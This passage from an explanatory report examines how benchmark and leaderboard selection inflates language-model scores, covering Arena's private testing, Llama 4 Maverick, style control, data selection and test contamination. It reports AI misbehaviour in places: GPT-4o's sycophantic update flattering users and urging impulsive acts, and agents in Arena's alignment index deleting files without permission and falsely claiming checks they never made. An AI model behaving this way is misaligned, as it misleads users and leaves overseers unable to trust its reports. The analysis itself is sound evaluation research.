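Cohere Labs also reported that individual models from Google and OpenAI had appeared in up to 34% of a day's battles, compared with 3.3% for Reka, a small company. These estimates are noisy because the researchers collected only about 150 battles a day. OpenAI's figure comes from 34 appearances in 100 battles, which gives a standard error of almost 5 percentage points. Each figure is also the company's highest rate for any model on any day, so the winner's curse inflates it.

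Developers can use past Arena prompts to prepare for future ones. In Cohere's data, 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 reappeared word for word in January 2025. To measure the possible benefit, Cohere Labs fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on three mixtures containing 0%, 30% or 70% Arena data, with the same number of training steps. It tested the three resulting models on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena users, with GPT-4o as the judge. The win rate against Llama 3.1 8B was 23.5% with no Arena data, 42.7% with 30% and 49.9% with 70%.

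LMArena objected that ArenaHard is a static test with an AI judge and no human votes, so it cannot show what would happen on the Arena. Cohere Labs points out that ArenaHard rankings have a 98.6% correlation with those of the Arena. But a correlation among existing models may weaken once developers train for the test, an example of Goodhart's law. Taken literally, the rise in win rate would equal a gain of about 200 Arena points, but the experiment provides no evidence that human votes would raise the model's score that much.

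The experiment shows that training on Arena data can greatly improve answers to Arena-style prompts, as scored by an AI judge. Cohere Labs interprets this as overfitting because MMLU accuracy did not improve, moving from 66.5% to 64.4% and then to 65.9%. But MMLU is a weak check, because a model could become much better at open-ended conversation without answering more multiple-choice questions correctly.

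Retiring models can also make the ratings less reliable, because the types of prompt change over time and an old model's score may reflect questions that users now ask less often. Cohere Labs found that 205 of the 243 public models averaged 10 or fewer battles during a period in March and April 2025, although LMArena officially listed only 47 models as retired. In a simulation with four models, the final ranking changed when one of them left before the mix of tasks shifted. The simulated models had very uneven skills (one beat another 90% of the time on one task and 20% on the other), so the effect on the real leaderboard may be much smaller.

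### The rules since 2025

LMArena made several of its promised changes in September 2025. The new policy explicitly allowed all developers to test multiple variants but set no maximum. LMArena also began to label a model's score "preliminary" if the model had been tested anonymously, until enough fresh votes had arrived after release. In its reply to Cohere Labs, LMArena had earlier proposed a narrower rule, which set the threshold at 2,000 fresh votes but applied only when more than 10 models had been in testing at once.

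The new label covers more models, but the policy doesn't specify how many votes are enough. Even after 2,000 fresh votes, luck would still inflate the score considerably if LMArena combined them with the old ones. If a developer had picked the best of 50 equally good variants after 3,000 votes each, the chosen variant's combined score would still be about 9 points too high on average.

Arena's April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, added a way to list a model shortly before its general release. The developer must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it intends to release, and must make it public within two weeks of the score. If the two models differ, Arena removes the listing until it can retest the model. These rules address Cohere Labs' complaint that nothing guaranteed that the model on the leaderboard matched the one available to customers.

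Developers cannot stop testing of a public model once it has begun, but they can still withdraw an unreleased one. The latest policy, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, keeps both rules and continues to allow multiple private variants. Cohere Labs had asked Arena to publish every variant's score and set a strict limit, such as three variants at a time. With the 15-point standard deviation assumed above, a limit of three would reduce the lasting gain from about 28 points to 12.

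Arena has done more to meet some of Cohere Labs' other requests. It now publishes a list of retired models. It also normally gives public models an equal chance of appearing in a battle, whereas the September 2025 policy favoured those with high or uncertain scores. Private tests can still take up much of the platform's capacity, because the rules reserve only 20% of battles for pairs of public models.

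Arena has also shown that it can exclude older votes from a score. In July 2026 it recalculated the results of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on four leaderboards using only votes from 1 July onwards, although the model had been on them since June. If Arena counted only votes cast after release for every privately tested model, the published scores would no longer include the luck that helped a variant get selected.

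## Releases tuned to what voters like

A company that releases whichever version scores highest on the Arena will tend to get a model whose answers people choose more often, whatever their reasons. Voters respond to correctness, but also to length, formatting and tone, and they can't always tell whether an answer is correct. In April 2025, Meta and OpenAI each had problems with a model that people had liked in comparisons or tests.

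### Llama 4 Maverick

When Meta released Llama 4 in early April 2025, it took second place on LMArena. The entry was "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", which differed from the Maverick model the public could download. Tweakers, a Dutch technology site, reported that Meta acknowledged using a separate version and had mentioned it in the small print next to the result. LMArena had no explicit rule against this at the time.

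LMArena still objected, saying in a statement that Willison (2025) quoted on 8 April that Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena released the results of more than 2,000 battles for the public to check, and promised to rank the downloadable version separately and update its policies.

Meta could have customised the model by training it on people's preferences, by choosing among variants, or both. Cohere Labs attributed 27 private variants from the months before the launch to Meta, which makes it plausible that Meta chose among variants, but nobody outside Meta has shown that the experimental version was one of them.

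The experimental version of Llama 4 may have earned its second place fairly, but a customer who chose Llama 4 for that rank would have downloaded a different model. This is misreporting in the sense used earlier, and collecting more votes for the experimental version could not have corrected it.

In January 2026, Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, discussed the case with the *Financial Times*. He said that the "results were fudged a little bit", according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. Slashdot's *Results Were Fudged* also quotes him as saying that the team "used different models for different benchmarks to give better results."

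Slashdot's headline calls LeCun's remark a confirmation of benchmark manipulation, but it's unclear how much the remark adds. He may have meant only that Meta used the experimental version on LMArena and the public one elsewhere, which Meta had already acknowledged. Or he may have meant that Meta switched models between other benchmarks, which would be a more serious charge, but neither report identifies any such benchmarks.

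LeCun was well placed to hear what happened, but he had said that he had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models after the first Llama. According to him, Mark Zuckerberg was "really upset" and lost confidence in everyone involved. Zuckerberg's reaction suggests more than a dispute over small print, though Llama 4's poor reception could also explain it. LeCun's remark doesn't support the stronger accusation that Meta trained on test questions.

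### What wins votes besides a correct answer

LMSYS, the group that ran Chatbot Arena in 2024, had already studied why some models ranked higher than their reputations suggested. Its *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced style control, which estimates how well a model would do if its answers matched its opponents' in style. The Bradley-Terry model predicts each vote from the difference in strength (β) between the two competing models, and style control adds a style term, γz, to that difference.

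Here z measures how the two answers differ in style, and γ measures how much that difference affects the vote. LMSYS gave each of four style features its own z and γ: length in tokens, number of headers, number of lists and number of bold phrases. For length, z is the difference between the two answers' lengths divided by their sum, then rescaled. Before rescaling, answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33, while answers of 500 and 520 tokens differ by 0.02.

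The regression estimates model strengths and style effects together. It can separate them because the same model writes longer answers to some prompts than to others. If a model does better against the same opponent when its answer is relatively long, the regression attributes the extra wins to length. The model's β is then its strength after controlling for style.

Length had by far the largest effect, with a coefficient of 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold phrases. If the rescaling makes one unit equal to one standard deviation, as is usual, a model whose answer is one unit longer than its opponent's gains the equivalent of about 43 Arena points, and would win 56% of votes against an otherwise equal model.

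The coefficient for lists was 0.111 without length in the regression, more than three times as high as with it. Much of the apparent preference for lists therefore arose because longer answers tend to contain more lists.

An effect of this size could easily influence which private variant a developer releases. In the earlier example, the true scores of 27 variants had a standard deviation of 15 points, and the winner kept a lead of 28 points under fresh votes. If the variants' average answer length varied with a standard deviation of a quarter of a unit, length would account for about half of the variance in their true scores and about 14 of the winner's 28 points.

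### How the rankings moved

The table shows how some models' overall ranks changed in August 2024. Models can tie, so several shared sixth place.

| Model | No control | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
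| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

The two small models, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini, fell furthest among those that had shared sixth place. LMSYS wrote that Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially, but the full correction did not change its overall rank. On a subset of hard prompts, it rose from fourth to third.

The result also depends on which features the analyst includes. Claude 3 Opus ranked 14th, eighth or tenth depending on the correction. An analyst cannot determine the right rank by statistics alone, because someone first has to decide which features count as style and which as substance.

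The first version did not include tone. Arena later added the number of emojis and a five-step tone scale from very negative to very positive, using a Gemini model to classify each conversation. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78%. Neutral answers lost to every other tone except negative. Very negative answers beat them 54% of the time, probably because some users ask a chatbot to insult them for fun.

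These are raw win rates, so if the better models are also more cheerful, part of the difference comes from quality. In the regression, which accounts for each model's strength, a positive tone still helped and a neutral one hurt.

With tone and emojis included, Llama-4-Maverick-Experimental and xAI's Grok-3 dropped in the ranking, while Claude 3.7 rose. This is the best available evidence that the experimental Maverick owed some of its rank to style. It also fits Willison's suspicion of the ranking, although his reason is weak evidence by itself: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model he used most, rarely reached the top ten.

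### What style control cannot catch

Style control can remove credit that a model deserves. In an example from LMSYS, a model explains its steps on a reasoning question. The explanation makes the answer longer and may also make it more likely to be correct, but the regression can attribute the resulting wins to length. LMSYS therefore called its analysis observational and proposed randomised trials, in which researchers could change an answer's length or formatting but not its content and see how the votes changed.

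The opposite error occurs when voters reward something that the regression doesn't measure. Developers who know that LMArena discounts length can still gain votes with a warmer tone, at least until the platform measures that too. Arena observed that newer models seemed more emotionally expressive than older ones. Style control may not have caused this, since a developer who kept the variants with the most votes would get the same result.

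Style control also can't detect an error that the voter misses. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji asked crowdworkers, experts and language models to judge deliberately flawed answers, and reported a worrying bias in how they rated factual errors. On the Arena, a false answer that convinces the voter counts as a win, and style control doesn't discount that win if the answer is neither longer nor more cheerful than its opponent's.

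Agreement is similar, because a user who proposes a bad plan may prefer the model that praises it, and the answer's length and number of headings don't show this. Measures of tone might detect some flattery, but a model can endorse a bad plan in neutral language.

### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. By 27 April, OpenAI had recognised that the updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring an earlier version the next day. The rollback took about 24 hours.

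OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the first of two post-mortems, attributes the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), reports that offline evaluations, which test a model on fixed datasets, generally looked good before the launch. So did the A/B tests, in which a small number of users tried the new version. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy.

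Before a launch, experienced OpenAI staff also spend time talking to the model, in what the company calls "vibe checks". Some said the new version felt slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not explicitly report sycophancy. OpenAI chose the scores over these impressions and launched the model because the users who tried it had responded well. It later called the decision "the wrong call".

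OpenAI's final decision was whether to release one candidate, which is at most one bit of selection. That is too little to have created such a complex pattern of behaviour, so the sycophancy must have come mainly from how OpenAI built the candidate. OpenAI then released it because its scores were positive.

Training on user feedback is the most likely source of the sycophancy. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, which OpenAI says can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. The outer loop's implicit reward therefore operated alongside a similar explicit reward.

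This overlap also made the A/B test a poor safeguard. OpenAI included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings among its measures for judging A/B tests, so it was partly checking the model against the signal it had trained on. A model that had learned to please users would likely pass. A larger test would hardly have helped, because it would have measured the same preference more precisely.

Selection may still have contributed at an earlier stage. OpenAI usually tests many small changes separately, then combines them into one model. The changes in this update, which also concerned memory and fresher data, had each looked beneficial individually, but OpenAI's early assessment was that each may have added to the sycophancy. If every change makes a model slightly more agreeable, and users like it slightly more each time, a team can approve all of them without noticing the cumulative effect.

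OpenAI has not published measurements that would separate these causes, and the account is the company's own description of its mistake. But it is unusually specific and includes facts that don't flatter the company, such as the testers' warning. The case is a reason to take human judgements more seriously when they conflict with the scores, as the Paritok developers' judgements did. Testers will sometimes be wrong too, though, and companies rarely publish the cases in which they ignored a vague worry and nothing happened.

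OpenAI afterwards promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to treat personality and other behavioural problems as grounds for stopping a launch. It also promised to act on qualitative warnings even when the A/B tests look good.

### Preference as part of usefulness

A preference score measures more than charm. People use chatbots for advice, writing and conversation, and many of these tasks have no answer key. A clear layout can make an answer easier to use, and an answer may be long because it covers what the user needed. LMArena describes its evaluation as "grounded in real-world uses", and it's hard to see how anyone could measure usefulness without asking users at some point.

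There is also some evidence that users benefit mainly from capability rather than style. In a draft paper on demand for language models, Caoui, an economist at the University of Toronto, estimates that improvements in intelligence account for 61% of the average user's welfare gain (how much better off the user becomes). For coding, the share is 71%. These estimates depend on a statistical model of users' choices.

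The case for following preferences is strongest when the task is mostly to please the user. In October 2026, Arena reported that it had trained image generators on 5 million of its users' votes, combined with rewards for meeting explicit criteria. The training moved one model, FLUX.2-dev, to second place on Arena's live text-to-image leaderboard. It may also have made the model better for many people, because someone who asks for a picture can usually see whether they like it.

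Someone who asks for medical or financial advice, by contrast, may need to hear something unwelcome, and may not discover for months that the answer was wrong. A vote cast immediately after the answer can't reflect what they learn later. OpenAI recognised this when it said it would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction in future, but developers usually want to release a model before long-term satisfaction can be measured.

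### Arena's alignment ranking

Arena has since begun to measure some things voters overlook. In July 2026 it launched a leaderboard that accounts for factual accuracy as well as human preference. On 8 October it introduced the Arena Alignment Index, which compares 27 models across 90,000 real agent sessions, in which the models used tools to carry out tasks.

According to IT之家's *短短 10 个月几乎翻倍，AI 模型评测平台 Arena 估值升至 31 亿美元*, the alignment ranking covers actions the user didn't request, misattributed facts or statements, and false claims to have finished a task. Several OpenAI models led the initial ranking, with Claude Opus 5.5 sixth and Claude Fable ninth. Arena found that alignment had improved across generations, but even leading models sometimes deleted files without permission or claimed to have made checks they hadn't made. A user who believes such a claim could easily give the model a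 good rating.

In December, Arena moved further from its original method with a safety leaderboard for 15 open-weight models. 凤凰网's *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026) reports that Arena took 735 dangerous requests from real conversations, ran each five times per model in an isolated environment and had other models grade the results. The models complied in about 15% of runs on average, ranging from 3.6% to 44.2%. Votes would be useless here, since a person who wants help with a fraud will presumably prefer the model that provides it. In 29.5% of cases, a model took an action before it refused, which someone judging only the final reply could miss.

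Using models as judges introduces another bias. Arena reported in September 2026 that language-model judges choose their own answers 70% more often than humans do. Arena also has a commercial interest in the companies it ranks, because it has sold evaluation services to AI developers since September 2025. Yet in its funding announcement, published the day it introduced the alignment ranking, it said that the world needs a neutral third party to test AI in real use.

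## Choosing training data and recipes by benchmark score

Developers also use benchmark scores to choose training data. They usually train small models on different data mixtures, score each model on a set of benchmarks, and use the best-scoring mixture for the large model, as in Hugging Face's ablations.

### From small trials to the full run

An influential early example is DataComp-LM (DCLM), a 2024 competition to find better ways of filtering web pages for training. Its best-performing dataset, DCLM-Baseline, came out of a series of trials that targeted MMLU and other benchmarks, according to *OLMoE* (2024), a paper on a model trained partly on that data. A small classifier picked pages that resembled either answers from Reddit's "Explain Like I'm Five" forum or examples from OpenHermes 2.5, a dataset for training assistants.

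Mizrahi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* that the competition's organisers found this pairing by testing candidate sources against benchmarks. In their own comparison, a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 64.8% on ten benchmarks when trained on pages chosen by such a classifier, and 63.3% when trained on unfiltered pages.

For Olmo 3, the Allen Institute replaced some of this trial and error with a formula. In *Olmix*, Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026) divide the training text into domains, such as web pages about software or literature, and look for the proportions that give the best average score. They first train a "swarm" of models with 30 million parameters, each on 3 billion tokens drawn from the domains in random proportions. They recommend at least 3(m + 1) models for m domains, which means 75 for the 24 web topics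 in their main study.

They then score every model on 52 tasks in mathematics, code and question answering, using the same bits-per-byte measure as Olmo 3's development suite (lower is better). For each task, they fit the curve

predicted bits per byte = c + exp(a₁p₁ + a₂p₂ + … + aₘpₘ),

where p₁ to pₘ are the domains' shares of the data. A domain that helps with the task gets a low value of a, and c is the error that no mixture can remove. The curves predict scores for mixtures that nobody has trained on, so software can search all possible proportions for the lowest predicted average. The search also limits repetition, because a mixture with 40% code would use each piece of code eight times as often as its natural rate if code made up only 5% of the available text.

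The experiment takes little compute. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, training the 75 swarm models takes about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations, roughly one 26,000th of what pre-training Olmo 3's 32-billion-parameter model required. Results from small models also predict those from larger ones fairly well. The rank correlation between mixture results from 30-million-parameter and 1-billion-parameter models was 0.90, though it fell to 0.73 when the smaller models had only 1 million parameters.

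When Chen and colleagues trained 1-billion-parameter models on mixtures chosen by several search methods, the mixture with the best predicted score performed worse than one that a penalty had kept closer to the natural proportions. They attribute this to noise in the fitted curves and in the step from small models to large ones. This is another case of the winner's curse, because an exact search for the best predicted score tends to pick a mixture whose score the curves overestimate. The effect may be severe here, since the search can adjust 23 proportions at once instead of picking one of 50 finished candidates.

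In a test with five successive changes to the available data, the best mixture improved on the natural proportions by 12% and matched their final performance in a third of the training steps. But the method chooses mixtures by their scores on mathematics, code and question answering, so a gain on those tasks doesn't show how much the model improved at anything else.

The choice of benchmarks also determines which data look good. As Chen and colleagues relaxed the limit on repetition, the search gave more weight to pages about software development and less to literature. The result might have differed with more tasks about novels and fewer about code. *A tour of data, eval, and scaling language models with Olmo* (Heineman, 2026), a set of slides on the same project, shows that a 7-billion-parameter model trained on Olmo 3's data predicts general web text less well than one trained on Olmo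 2's data, but mathematics and code better. A team that judged data by how well its models predict web text would have kept the older mixture.

### Selecting documents that resemble benchmark questions

Mixing domains doesn't separate useful pages from useless ones on the same topic. Mizrahi and colleagues studied what happens when developers openly select individual documents for their similarity to benchmark questions. Their method, benchmark-targeted ranking (BETR), starts with a sample of 10 million web documents and more than 14,000 example questions from the target benchmarks. The questions normally come from the benchmarks' published training sets, not the tests themselves.

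An embedding model converts each document and question into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar content get similar lists. For each question, BETR ranks the sampled documents by similarity. A document's score is its best rank for any question, so a document that closely matches one question scores better than a document that loosely matches many. BETR then trains a fast classifier to separate the top 10% of the sample from the rest, and uses it to score the full collection of trillions of tokens. By default, the developer trains on the top-scoring 10%.

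Mizrahi and colleagues trained more than 500 models to compare BETR with other filters. To reach a given average score on ten standard benchmarks, models trained on BETR's selection needed 1.8 to 2.8 times less compute than models trained on the best existing selections, and 4.7 times less than models trained on unfiltered text. At the largest scale tested, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on BETR's selection averaged 66.5%, compared with 64.8% for one trained on the DCLM filter's selection.

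The gain did not depend on using test questions. In smaller trials, choosing data to match the benchmarks' training questions gave an average score of 62.3%, compared with 62.4% for the test questions. Removing web pages that contained test questions lowered the average by only 0.2 points.

BETR can also target a single benchmark. The table shows scores for 7-billion-parameter models trained on 140 billion tokens. HellaSwag tests common sense by having the model choose the most plausible continuation of a passage, and TriviaQA tests factual recall.

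| Benchmark aimed at | HellaSwag | MMLU | TriviaQA | Average of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 61.5 | 28.7 | 15.6 | 54.1 |
| MMLU | 50.8 | 53.0 | 25.3 | 56.9 |
| TriviaQA | 50.4 | 42.2 | 48.8 | 58.7 |
| All ten | 59.9 | 48.9 | 40.4 | 62.3 |

Selecting for HellaSwag alone left the model barely above chance on MMLU, where random guessing scores 25%. Selecting for all ten benchmarks produced a model with close to the best score on both HellaSwag and MMLU, and the best average by a wide margin.

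On 39 other benchmarks, though, the model aimed at the standard ten dropped to third place. It averaged 44.2%, compared with 46.3% for the DCLM filter and 46.4% for a version of BETR aimed at those 39. Mizrahi and colleagues present this as an example of Goodhart's law. However, both higher-scoring models had a known advantage that the third-place model lacked. The BETR version targeted the 39 benchmarks directly, and the benchmarks come from DCLM's own evaluation suite, which the DCLM project used to compare datasets.

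The reverse experiment is better evidence of how much improvement carries over to other benchmarks. Choosing data to target the 39 benchmarks raised the average on the standard ten by 1.7 points over unfiltered text, while targeting the ten themselves raised it by 3.2. On a second collection of web text, the gains were 1.7 and 2.6 points. Targeting other benchmarks therefore produced between half and two thirds of the gain from targeting the ten directly. This required a variety of targets, since going from one benchmark to five brought no improvement on the standard ten, but adding more after that did.

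### Practising the type of question

A model can also get better at a benchmark by practising its type of question, even if it never sees a test item. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this training on the test task. The term covers explicit practices, such as adding instructions and answers to the pre-training data, and an implicit one, in which developers choose a data mixture by its benchmark scores. They cite Gemma and Llama 3 as examples of the implicit practice. They don't consider any of this misconduct, and they think it may be unavoidable.

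To measure the effect, they compared 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. They split them into older and newer models at November 2023, because technical reports began to mention such practices around then. With the same training compute, the newer models scored on average 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K.

They then trained every model on the same set of practice questions before testing it again. The set contained about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K, and each model was trained on it three times. Older models improved much more than newer ones, and the remaining difference between the two groups was small and not statistically significant.

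Equal scores after practice could have other explanations, so Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also tried to create the gap themselves. They copied each sufficiently large older model, trained the copy for one pass on the practice material and left the original unchanged. The trained copies gained a lead over the originals similar to that of the newer models. The lead disappeared when both groups were trained further on the practice material.

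Another experiment changed only the format of the questions. ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag are usually scored by checking which answer the model gives the highest probability, without listing the options. Newer models had no clear advantage under this method, but they had a large one when the researchers rewrote the same questions in MMLU's format, with lettered options. Their lead on MMLU disappeared when the researchers tested it without listing the options. The newer models were mainly better at answering questions in multiple-choice format, and memorised test questions can't easily explain this pattern because the questions stayed the same.

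Equalising practice also changed how individual models compared. On GSM8K, models moved an average of 7.7 places in the ranking of 56, and one moved 21. On MMLU, they moved an average of 4.8 places. Qwen 1.5 had looked clearly better than Llama 2 and Pythia, an older family of open models, but after practice all three scored about the same for a given amount of compute. The apparent improvement since November 2023 in the best score for a given amount of compute shrank to about a sixth of its original size.

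The GSM8K result is harder to interpret than the MMLU one. A model trained on 600,000 mathematics problems may learn mathematics in addition to the exam format. The newer models' 19-point lead could therefore have reflected real skill, which the older models then acquired from the practice material. A customer who wanted a model that could already solve such problems would have been right to prefer a newer one, because the ordinary score measures what a model can do as released, while the adjusted score measures how good it could become with training.

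These models date from 2024 or earlier, and developers have since become more open about the practice. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately put instructions and worked reasoning into Olmo 3's second training stage to prepare the model for later stages. Heineman describes the stage's aim in slides as "Boost data that closely match post-train capability targets". If most developers now do the same, differences in practice may distort comparisons between new models less than they did in 2024. Comparisons with older models would still need the adjustment.

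### Environments modelled on benchmarks

In reinforcement learning, a training environment consists of tasks, the tools a model may use and a program that checks the result. A benchmark for coding agents has the same parts. A developer who wants a higher score can therefore write new tasks of the same type and reward the model for solving them. This moves the benchmark's influence from the outer loop into the inner loop. With 1,500 such tasks and eight attempts at each, the checking program would score 12,000 attempts at the benchmark's type of work in every pass.

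Some prominent researchers believe this is common. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that the real reward hackers are researchers who focus too much on evaluations. Reward hacking normally means that a model earns reward without doing what its developers wanted. In his review of 2025, Andrej Karpathy, another OpenAI co-founder, argued that laboratories build training environments close to the benchmarks they want to do well on. Both men know how such laboratories work, but they were giving opinions rather than reporting measurements.

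Documents from developers show how closely training tasks and benchmarks can be related, but give less evidence of motives. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes 1,535 tasks for training agents. The developers compared these tasks with 3,251 items from 12 groups of benchmarks, including three versions of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark for command-line work. They searched for identical passages, near-duplicates and tasks with the same meaning, since reused problems would make it hard to tell capability from memorisation.

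This check is more thorough than a search for copied text alone. But it is designed to find reused problems, so a new task that requires the same type of work as a benchmark item could pass. Developers felt they needed such a check, which suggests that the training tasks and benchmarks involve similar work. It doesn't show that anyone designed the tasks to resemble a benchmark.

Ettinger and colleagues make the connection more explicit. They trained one family of Olmo 3 models by reinforcement learning on "four benchmarking domains": mathematics, code, precise instruction following and a general mix. Their stated purpose was to give researchers a clean setting for comparing training methods, so this isn't evidence that they tried to inflate scores either. Large commercial laboratories rarely publish their training environments, so Sutskever's and Karpathy's claims remain plausible but largely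 unconfirmed.

### Whether the gains carry over

Aiming at a benchmark does no harm if the benchmark is a good sample of the skill. Data that help a model solve new mathematics problems probably teach it some mathematics. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compare the practice to altitude training before the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City. Runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage, but the organisers didn't ban altitude training, and athletes came to regard it as excellent preparation.

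A developer can test this defence by checking whether gains also appear on tasks it did not use to make development choices. The Allen Institute planned for this in *Tulu 3* (2024), a recipe for turning base models into assistants. The team chose data mixtures, algorithms and hyperparameters using one suite of benchmarks, without looking at scores on a second suite that covered the same skills except safety. A gain that appeared only on the first suite would have revealed overfitting.

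More recent evidence comes from the four benchmarks that Ettinger and colleagues set aside when developing Olmo 3. The table compares the 32-billion-parameter base model with its predecessor, Olmo 2, on benchmarks that guided development and on unseen benchmarks for related skills. LBPP is a programming test.

| Skill | Development suite, Olmo 2 → Olmo 3 | Unseen benchmark, Olmo 2 → Olmo 3 |
|---|---|---|
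| Code | 20.5 → 39.7 | LBPP: 8.2 → 21.8 |
| Mathematics | 53.9 → 61.9 | DeepMind Math: 22.0 → 29.6 |
| Multiple choice, science and technology | 75.3 → 74.5 | MMLU-Pro: 46.9 → 49.7 |
| Multiple choice, other subjects | 84.2 → 85.6 | MMLU-Pro, as above |

Scores on the unseen benchmarks rose a lot where the development scores did, and only slightly where the development scores barely moved. The score on the fourth unseen benchmark, a collection of reasoning tasks called BBH, rose from 64.6 to 77.6. The smaller Olmo 3 model improved similarly. This is good evidence that Olmo 3's gains in code and mathematics reflect real skills and not just familiarity with the development benchmarks.

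The comparison of Olmo 3 with Olmo 2 on unseen benchmarks is weaker evidence about the effect of selecting by score. The two differ in many ways, including data that might have helped regardless of how the team chose it. The unseen benchmarks also test skills the team was trying to improve, so they can't show what happened to skills that nobody was measuring.

Olmo 3's lead over Marin 32B, an open model from Stanford, is smaller on the unseen tests than on the development suite. In mathematics, it falls from 12.6 points on the suite to 2.9 on DeepMind Math, and in code from 8.9 to 4.5 on LBPP. Benchmark-specific skill would produce this pattern, but so could unseen tests that are harder or cover different topics, since a point on one benchmark isn't equivalent to a point on another.

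One unseen benchmark per skill is also a weak check, because two mathematics benchmarks can rank the same models in opposite orders. Gaperon 8B, another open model, scored 16.9 on the development suite's mathematics, while the small Olmo 3 model scored 54.7. On DeepMind Math, Gaperon led by 34.1 to 23.7.

The same problem appears in instruction following. IFEval and IFBench both test whether a model follows precise instructions. Five of the assistants in Ettinger and colleagues' comparison scored between 85% and 87% on IFEval, but between 31% and 58% on IFBench. A developer who selected recipes by IFEval alone would have seen almost no difference between these models.

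Averages can hide losses as well. On the development suite's questions that require free-form answers, the smaller Olmo 3 model averaged 72.5 and its predecessor 72.4. The score on DROP, which tests reasoning about a given passage, rose from 61.5 to 71.5, while the score on *Jeopardy!* quiz questions fell from 70.8 to 60.4. This change would probably suit someone who uses the model to analyse documents, but it makes the model worse at answering factual questions.

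## Benchmark questions in reinforcement-learning training sets

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses a prompt set of questions whose answers a program can check. Most mathematics and programming benchmarks consist of such questions. If benchmark questions are in the prompt set, the program rewards the model for the answers the benchmark would mark correct. The model's average reward on those questions is then its benchmark score, and training raises that score directly.

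### How test questions get into a prompt set

Benchmark questions can enter training sets by accident, because developers who need checkable problems turn to the same contests and websites as benchmark designers. Many RLVR experiments in 2025 used a dataset called DeepScaleR, which *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (Xin, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes as a mix of problems from the MATH collection, the AMC and AIME mathematics contests, and other sources. Researchers who trained on it often tested on MATH-500, AMC 2023 and AIME 2024. DeepScaleR's makers tried to remove duplicates and test items, but any they did not recognise would have stayed in the dataset.

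Even a careful developer can include exact copies of benchmark questions in its training data. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez et al., 2026) found exact copies of at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic's test set in the reinforcement learning data for the Instruct version of Olmo 3. ZebraLogic is a benchmark of logic puzzles on which the Olmo team reports results. The team, which had kept four other benchmarks unseen until release, has since fixed the error.

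Some researchers openly train models on test questions. Test-time reinforcement learning, a method from 2025, trains a model on the test questions without their answers and rewards each response that matches the majority of its attempts.

Other test questions enter training sets in a changed form. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) lists paraphrases, fragments of solutions, online discussions and examples written by other models. Test questions can also enter as translations. Developers who ask a model to rewrite old problems as new training material can also produce many variants of test questions without noticing.

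### Why filters miss reworded questions

The usual filters search for identical strings of text. GPT-3's developers looked for shared runs of 13 words, and GPT-4's looked for 50 characters. Suppose a benchmark asks, "A tank holds 240 litres and a pump removes 15 litres a minute. How long does it take to empty?" A training question might read, "At 15 litres per minute, how many minutes will a pump need to drain a 240-litre tank?" The two have the same solution but no long string in common, so these filters would miss the match. A Chinese translation would share little more than the numbers, and a synthetic variant might change those too.

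Spiesberger and colleagues measured how often such filters fail. They converted 1% of Olmo 3's pre-training data and all of its post-training data into embeddings, found the closest matches to each benchmark question, and had a language model judge whether the pairs were equivalent. They then ran published filters on the confirmed near-duplicates. The filter used for Olmo 3 removed 5.8% of the near-duplicates for CodeForces, a set of programming contest problems, and 0.1% for MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. Combining all the filters they tried removed only 10.9% for CodeForces and 0.6% for MBPP.

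They found near-duplicates for every MBPP problem and 76% of CodeForces problems. But they define near-duplicates broadly, also counting training examples that pose a more general task or supply the key insight. One of their MBPP examples asks for a function that flattens a nested list, a common exercise for people learning Python. Near-duplicates of such tasks are hard to distinguish from ordinary teaching material.

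The CodeForces figure may also be too high. Spiesberger and colleagues call it a lower bound because their judge missed some duplicates, but the judge also wrongly accepted up to 5.5% of pairs that the researchers had labelled as different. They checked up to 100 matches per problem in each dataset, so even a low error rate could produce false duplicates for many problems. A stronger model rechecked the accepted pairs, but if 1% of unrelated pairs still passed and the errors were independent, 63% of problems would have at least one false duplicate among 100 matches. A safer figure is the 28% of CodeForces problems whose single closest match was a duplicate. False duplicates hardly affect the MBPP result, since about 40% of the close matches there were duplicates.

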